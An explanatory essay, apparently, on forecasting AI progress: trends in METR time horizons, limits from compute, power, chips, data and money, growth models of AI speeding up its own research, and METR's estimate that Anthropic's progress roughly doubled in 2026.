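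Their explanation of why growth might stop has held up better than the date they gave. They treat capability as the product of separate technologies, such as the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that if the curves' midpoints are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially at first, slows as the technologies level off one after another, and plateaus after the last one does. With a fixed set of technologies, the growth rate can only fall. Measured growth has sped up since 2023, so a new technology must have joined the set, and in their account it was reasoning.

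When Ge and colleagues fitted this version to the data, the midpoint fell in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast departs from METR's after about July 2026. METR's rebuilt November chart still showed a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so that slowdown had not appeared either. But Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their claim that growth ends if breakthroughs end is consistent with everything METR has measured since.

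### How long a mysterious trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for wrongly predicted plateaus. The runners-up were repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off and repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise. Alexander accepts that all exponentials end, but argues that they don't tend to end just when somebody happens to be analysing them. His three cases were picked for being embarrassing, so they cannot show how often such predictions fail, but they do show that knowing a trend must end eventually is not enough to predict when.

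For people who have no model of the causes, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which a trend should last about as long again as it already has. If it has run for a years, the chance that it continues for at least another t years is

a / (a + t).

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *a* is seven, and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The same formula gives the trend a 79% chance of lasting the 23 months in the worked example and a 67% chance of lasting 41 months.

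These figures depend heavily on which trend one counts. Alexander also states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed. The horizon trend last changed around the start of 2024, so the four-month trend was less than three years old in September 2026. By this rule, it then had about a 58% chance of lasting another 23 months, although the next change could be a further speed-up. Alexander says he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution would mean for AI. The rule doesn't allow a confident prediction that growth is about to stop, but it is too crude to support a particular date.

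Slowing down is only one way to depart from an exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. They matched the past about equally well and gave these average dates for reaching two horizons at 50% success:

| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
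| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice among the three shapes that keep growing changes the forecast by ten months for the nearer target and by two and a half years for the further one. Moss did not try a line with a single break, the kind of shape that did best in Epoch AI's tests. A line with one break fits the record well, but a forecaster who accepts that break has to allow for another in the future.

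### Bare trends and causal models

Moore's law is the standard example of successful forecasting from a trend alone. The number of transistors on a microchip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, while engineers replaced one manufacturing method after another. A forecaster who understood the limits of the current method but could not foresee the next one would have predicted the end of the trend too early.

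Airspeed is Alexander's example of a technology trend that broke. The speed record climbed through three or four generations of technology, starting with propellers, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The last type of engine had reached its limit, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a better one. Like the transistor trend, the airspeed trend had already survived several changes of technology, so surviving such changes doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. An engineer could have worked out the engines' limit, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay to develop a better type.

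Extrapolating a trend without modeling its causes is most reliable over a period that is short compared with the trend's history, while the known inputs can still grow and someone still has a reason to pay for them. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by 2028 roughly meets these conditions. Extending the same trend to 2035 doesn't, because chips, power and other inputs may run short around 2030. Forecasting beyond that point requires a model of what drives the trend.

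The weakness of such models is that they contain many numbers nobody has measured. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33. More parameters can make a model more realistic, but they also make it easier to overfit and harder to understand.

One parameter in the larger model sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon is. METR notes a good argument that the trend must eventually outpace an exponential, because an AGI would have no limit on the length of its tasks and so would have an infinite horizon. There is little data on how quickly this happens. In a simplified version, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A working month is then about 18 months away and a working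 year about 25, instead of 23 and 38 with a constant doubling time. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the doubling times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9). If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, a working year is almost five years away.

In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this one parameter can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2050. The milestone is the point when AI matters more to a company's coding than all its human software engineers. A detailed causal model with such a free parameter is no more certain than a simple trend extrapolation, and its uncertainty is harder to see.

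### Whether a month means what an hour means

The worked example also goes well beyond the longest tasks in METR's set at the time, which took a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, the statisticians who found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, where horizons rise sharply with little real improvement in AI, or a steep one, where large improvements barely raise them.

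Moore's law describes transistor counts, which are direct physical measurements, whereas an AI system's time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks.

Long tasks also differ in kind from short ones. All the tasks in METR's original set are self-contained, while most human work that takes months involves other people. METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI with one might be able to replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no feedback. METR says the question has no right answer without tasks that involve going back and forth with a human.

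O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend the seven-month trend to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, though they add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. In their projection, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows 5,000-fold, but capability need not grow in proportion. An engineer who can run a two-year project is more capable than one who can be trusted only with an afternoon's work, but hardly a thousand times more.

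### Choosing the threshold

Even with a perfect forecast of horizons, forecasters would have to choose a threshold, including how reliable the AI must be, because no measurement determines it. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to METR, but measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths. Forecasters therefore use the 80% horizon, which METR can estimate, and try to make up for the lower reliability by requiring a longer horizon.

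In its original model, the AI Futures Project chose an 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, extended the trend to that level, and calculated how much effective compute that would take. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Along with new data, these changes moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

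Forecasters set and revise the threshold by judgement. If they lower it whenever a model exceeds their expectations, part of the change in their forecast dates comes from their impressions of current models rather than from the trend. The range of defensible thresholds is also very wide. Moss works through an example in which the threshold for the same milestone is 125 years. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven.

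A one-year threshold doesn't produce Kokotajlo's date on its own either. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of 70 minutes, a steady four-month doubling reaches a working year only in autumn 2029. A median of mid-2028 requires growth to speed up, so it depends on the rate of acceleration, which nobody can measure well.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about how far growth would outpace an exponential. The forecasters added revenue and coding uplift as anchors, and preferred uplift.

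Uplift, u, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is u − 1, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this grows exponentially. The waiting time has the same form as before:

t = d · log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, which would have to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

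The threshold is much less of a problem here. The full model's median requirement was 32, not 20, and using it would delay the date by less than four months. The uncertainty is mostly in the starting value. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder 13 months away, and one of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, puts it 44 months away. Careful experiments can narrow that range, but none available today can settle whether the right horizon is one year or 125 years.

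The AI Futures Project passed over revenue as a measure in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), partly because nobody knew what level of revenue would count as AGI. A narrower milestone makes that question easier. In a later discussion of its April forecast, the group suggested watching for the point where AI for coding was about to earn more than all software engineers combined.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which Eli Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, since the same people chose the inputs and started from their own model's figure when they set the uplift threshold. After combining the anchors, they still disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, the median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo,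 January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier again, this time because of new evidence about a cause. METR had attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI that helped with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI systems would probably become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer them to the best human team working without AI.

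## Bottlenecks in compute, money, data and people

Premise 2, that growth can continue for some years, depends on whether AI companies can keep getting enough compute, money, data and people. A shortage of any of these is a bottleneck, which slows progress without ending it. The evidence for continued growth is good until about 2028 and much weaker after that.

### How firm the twelvefold figure is

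The twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute is the product of two estimates, fourfold for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. The fourfold figure is more reliable, because researchers can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth at four to five times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a figure of five times a year for language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

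Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency as directly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizons to estimate that it grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

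*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that improvements found in small experiments mostly keep working in much larger models, and that some help more there. The researchers trained small models of older and newer designs with varying amounts of compute. Most of the refinements they tested gave modest gains that stayed about the same at every size. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an efficiency advantage over the design it replaced that grew from about eightfold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolate that this advantage reaches the hundreds at the training compute typical of notable models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Their models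 had at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures are long extrapolations, and the study leaves out reasoning models.

If this is right, part of each year's threefold gain comes from an old invention that helps more as companies train larger models. Multiplying that gain by the fourfold growth in compute still describes past progress. But a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly should also expect the yearly gain to be less than threefold.

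### The 2024 study and what has happened since

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible, which is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and if that kept growing fourfold a year, it would also reach about 2 × 10²⁹ after six years.

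| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (calculations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

So far, developers are roughly on course. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. At the old pace, the remaining 400-fold increase would take 4.3 years, until late 2029.

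Data-centre construction is also keeping up. The 2030 run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, and the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate a single site would reach 20 million in early 2029. Planned sites suggest slower growth, with Meta expecting its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That implies a doubling time of about eleven months, which would delay a 20-million site until spring 2030. Companies can also split a run between sites, so the 2030 run still looks feasible.

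The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With supply growing at that rate, training compute can grow fivefold a year only while the leading developers take a rising share of the chips or use them for longer on each run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use kept growing fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two years.

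Longer training runs also help only for a while, because a company that trains one model for more than a year misses out on better chips and algorithms developed during the run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that even if developers accepted three-year runs, compute scaling would slow by about 2031, with an 80% interval of 2028 to 2039.

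### Chips and the machines that print them

At the time of Epoch AI's study, two steps limited the supply of AI chips: producing memory and packaging, which joins the memory to a processor. Silicon was not scarce, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, needed only about 5% of one of its advanced production lines for the H100s expected in 2024. It could meet rising demand by switching production from phone chips to AI chips.

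According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips took up about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity by 2026. That share can double only once more, after which output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. The factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones that advanced chips require. Even at full capacity, ASML might deliver only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56) instead of 300%.

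Much depends on that 20%, and the evidence for it is fairly thin. It consists of remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel in an interview and a forecast by the AI Futures Project that agrees with them.

### Electricity

To estimate the power for the 2030 run, Epoch AI began with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip accounted for 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

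The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting 6 gigawatts to the right place. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026, and companies can build a site of that size in about two years.

The price of power is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that even if AI companies had to pay for new power plants, power would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Delays are harder to overcome with money. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but a new plant waits about five years on average for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten.

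The whole industry's demand for electricity is a bigger problem than the demand from any single training run. 80,000 Hours expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%.

### Data and the time one step takes

In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Training works best when parameters and data increase in proportion, so 30 times the data supports 30 times the parameters and about 900 times the compute. That would allow a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ calculations, somewhat short of the 2030 target. Images and video would probably make up the difference, but nobody knows how useful a second of video is for training compared with a sentence, so the table gives a wide range for data.

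Reinforcement learning has since eased the data shortage for tasks whose answers can be checked, because one model's correct solutions can be used to train the next. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that natural text will run out around 2029 and that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. If so, generated solutions are a poor replacement for new text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

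The remaining technical constraint is time. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of data, so one batch has to finish before the next can start. A run therefore takes at least the number of batches multiplied by the time per batch. Adding chips reduces the time per batch only up to a point, because the network's layers run one after another and signals between chips take time. On 2024 hardware, each layer adds at least 110 microseconds per batch when the chips are in one server, and about 400 in a cluster of the largest useful size.

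Those delays seem tiny, and for runs of up to nine months Epoch AI put the resulting limit at least 15 times above its 2030 target. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between chips becomes a problem above 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, a tenth of the target. The trend from Grok 4 would reach that level in early 2028, though much larger batches might get round the problem.

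### Money

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so most of the growth in training compute has come from spending more.

The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion when it had the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100. At that price, the equivalent of 20 million H100s for the 2030 run would cost $1 trillion. If prices keep falling at the same rate for three and a half years, the cost would fall to about $250 billion, in line with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of hundreds of billions.

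AI companies already spend enough to make this imaginable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in June 2026, a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, the money for any faster spending has to come from lenders, shareholders or savings, so it depends on how confident investors remain.

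Investors may not want to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects them to fund one step, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Larger projects also take longer to finish, so each wait gets longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue to 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

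### Researchers

Algorithmic progress requires people as well as chips. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so a constant rate of progress requires a growing number of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, doubling roughly every 15 months, though many of them are not researchers. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years.

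80,000 Hours expects this growth to continue until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s as talented people become scarce, unless AI can do their work by then. This is the least precise of the forecasts, since nobody has a good count of the people who advance frontier AI.

### How two years become seven

In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd combines these constraints to argue that compute and research staff, which are growing unusually fast now, will probably grow much more slowly from some point between 2028 and 2032. He estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed sharply.

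On his figures, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. The table shows how long the same increase would take if training compute grew by only 50% a year, under different assumptions about algorithms.

| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow 144-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2 years |
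| Only compute slows | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.3 years |
| Efficiency takes twice as long to double | 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.6× | 5.2 years |
| Efficiency slows as much as compute | 1.5× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 6.8 years |

Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to take the last row seriously. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the amount of compute available for experiments sets their pace. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow at a rate g, then

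growth of the time horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when compute for experiments rises by 1%. Both are constants, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth, and a four-month doubling time becomes eight months. If the model also includes human researchers, horizon growth drops by about 45% instead of 50%.

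Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. They call this evidence limited. They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

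That date already looks too late, because it is based on the seven-month doubling time. On that trend, week-long tasks would have arrived in 2028, but the best models could do them by November 2026. The faster AI improves before the slowdown, the less progress is left to make after it. In the earlier worked example, month-long tasks at 80% reliability arrive in August 2028, just as growth in compute might begin to slow. Reaching year-long tasks takes another 14 months at the present pace, but about four years at the pace in the last row of the table.

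Todd concludes that AGI will either arrive by around 2030 or become less likely in each later year. Developers now achieve slightly more than one tenfold increase in effective compute a year. In the slowest case, each increase would take just over three years. If every tenfold increase has the same chance of producing AGI, the chance in any given year would then fall by about 70%, and ten slow years would carry about the same chance as three current ones. AGI would be less likely in, say, 2034 than in 2029, but the chance of it arriving at some point in the 2030s could still be substantial. The argument is also weaker if AGI requires an idea that doesn't depend much on compute.

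### Whether revenue or new methods could help

If AI earns enough, companies can pay to remove some of the bottlenecks. Frontier AI revenue is now about $100 billion a year and would pass $1 trillion in about two years if it kept tripling each year. TSMC has invested $150 billion in the past five years, so customers with that much revenue could pay for many factories. Rental prices for AI chips suggest that the demand for compute is real. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported earlier in 2026 that these prices had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

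Higher prices, however, don't produce chips immediately, because factories, lithography machines and grid connections take years to build. Revenue that arrives in 2028 would mostly relieve shortages in the early 2030s, so it could shorten the slowdown without preventing it. Revenue also depends on AI getting better. If progress stalls, sales growth will probably slow, and companies may not have the money for the next expansion. In the bad case described in *Slowdown After 2028*, where AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until around 2050.

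New methods could help sooner because they need no new factories. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. A tenfold gain saves about 11 months at the present pace but would save more than three years in the slowest case in the table, so such a discovery matters more once compute is scarce. Companies are also getting more out of the chips they have. Over the past year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

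Such methods are harder to find with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even do worse than the method it should replace. Researchers short of compute could therefore test an invention as important as the transformer and abandon it.

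## AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of a slowdown around 2030 mostly assume that people will still be doing AI research. If AI does a growing share of it, algorithms could improve faster even while chips are scarce. This process, called research feedback, is the main reason to expect the trend in capabilities to steepen.

### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

A standard equation from the economics of growth describes how research turns into better technology:

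(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.

Here A is the level of the technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ determines how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by 52%, not 100%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier improvements. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless the input rises.

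While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of I, so each doubling of research input eventually produces λ/β doublings of A.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so I rises in proportion to A. Writing I = cA, where c is a constant, gives

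(dA/dt)/A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β).

If λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive. Each doubling of A then speeds up research by more than the increased difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, so growth accelerates. If λ/β is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows, even though AI does all the research. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose research labour L and compute for experiments C matter equally, so that I = √(L · C). If L rises in proportion to A while C stays fixed, the input I rises only with the square root of A, and the exponent becomes λ/2 − β. Acceleration then requires λ/β above 2.

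The table shows some illustrative cases. The first doubling always takes eight months, which is close to the present pace for algorithms.

| Assumptions | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, ample compute | 7% shorter | 5 years |
| λ = β, ample compute | The same | 6.7 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.75, ample compute | 11% longer | 11 years |
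| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, compute for experiments fixed | 15% longer | 13 years |

The top and bottom rows have the same λ and β, so only the supply of compute determines whether growth accelerates or fades. If compute for experiments keeps growing, progress does not fade to nothing. With the numbers in the bottom row, software would eventually grow 1.5 times as fast as compute, and slower growth in compute would slow it in proportion. Compute could also limit progress more strictly. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of compute, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

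A ratio just above 1 does not produce a sudden explosion either, since in the top row a thousandfold gain arrives less than two years sooner. Nobody knows the ratio with much confidence, because estimating it requires a good measure of A, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely.

The equation also shows why a year of fast progress is hard to interpret. If AI doubled every researcher's output and then stopped improving, growth would jump, then gradually fall back to its old rate. During the first year, this would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

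### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

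METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

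The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz also thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in the pace. He points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for it. It is still unclear how much of the change reflects the switch to reasoning models, which Epoch AI had found to improve two to three times as fast as other models. The earlier period in METR's comparison includes models of both kinds, so its average pace may be lower than the pace of reasoning models alone.

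METR's estimate of the cause is less certain than its estimate of the speed. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors mattering more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

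Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

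In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in a private version of the report was a speed-up of just below two. The company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a similar speed-up, 1.97, from one of the indicators in that report.

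Two organisations that saw the internal data therefore arrived at similar numbers, but from largely the same data. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

Based on the public evidence, a recent speed-up is likely, but its size is uncertain, and whether it will last is much less clear. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. It is also hard in principle to determine how much of a speed-up is due to AI. METR (2026) explained in a July note that this requires separate estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed, and that any acceleration becomes visible only after the better model exists.

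### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Reports from inside AI companies often give numbers much larger than two. Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this would mean for research, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. In the simplest model, their research output is the square root of their code output multiplied by the square root of everything else they produce, such as ideas, experiments and writing. If code output rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, research output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8.

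Because research also needs compute, Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research and development rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. By this formula, the 2.8-fold increase in output from eight times as much code makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast.

An eightfold increase in code implies that researchers' total output rises about threefold, almost regardless of how well code can substitute for other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers move their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees enough time for other work that their total output rises 2.75 times. If the two are good substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so they need to code only about four times as fast to produce eight times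 the code, and their total output rises 3.1 times. These assumptions rule out a strict bottleneck outside coding, because researchers facing one would have had no reason to more than double their code.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. At the middle of that range, Anthropic's code would really have increased 4.4-fold and researchers' output only about twofold. Researchers also build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate charts of a project's tasks. Kwa still thinks that coding agents have probably raised researchers' output more than twofold, and that 2.5-fold is a reasonable central estimate.

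AI use is an even less direct measure of progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour in the research organisation. This figure measures how much work the agents do, and much of that work could matter little.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, starting from doubled progress and asking how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

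Training compute grows at its own pace, so any speedup in overall progress has to come from software. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold a year, doubling the overall rate requires software to progress 3.3 times as fast. Cotra assumes 2 to 3 times. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times on her assumption. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more help. She guesses that the necessary increase in labour is now about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days to work for each day that passes. Anthropic staff have informally put it at about twelvefold.

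Cotra's tenfold figure is far higher than Kwa's 2.5. Timing explains some of the difference, since Kwa's data end in June and code output had risen from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in about half a year. Kwa also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. But the gap is still a reason to doubt that AI alone has nearly doubled Anthropic's progress. If Kwa's 1.8 applies to software only, effective compute would grow about 1.35 times as fast as before.

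Staff reports cannot establish how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, but their error shows how poorly people can judge their own speed.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. The increase of 0.7 is roughly 80% of the extra 0.9.

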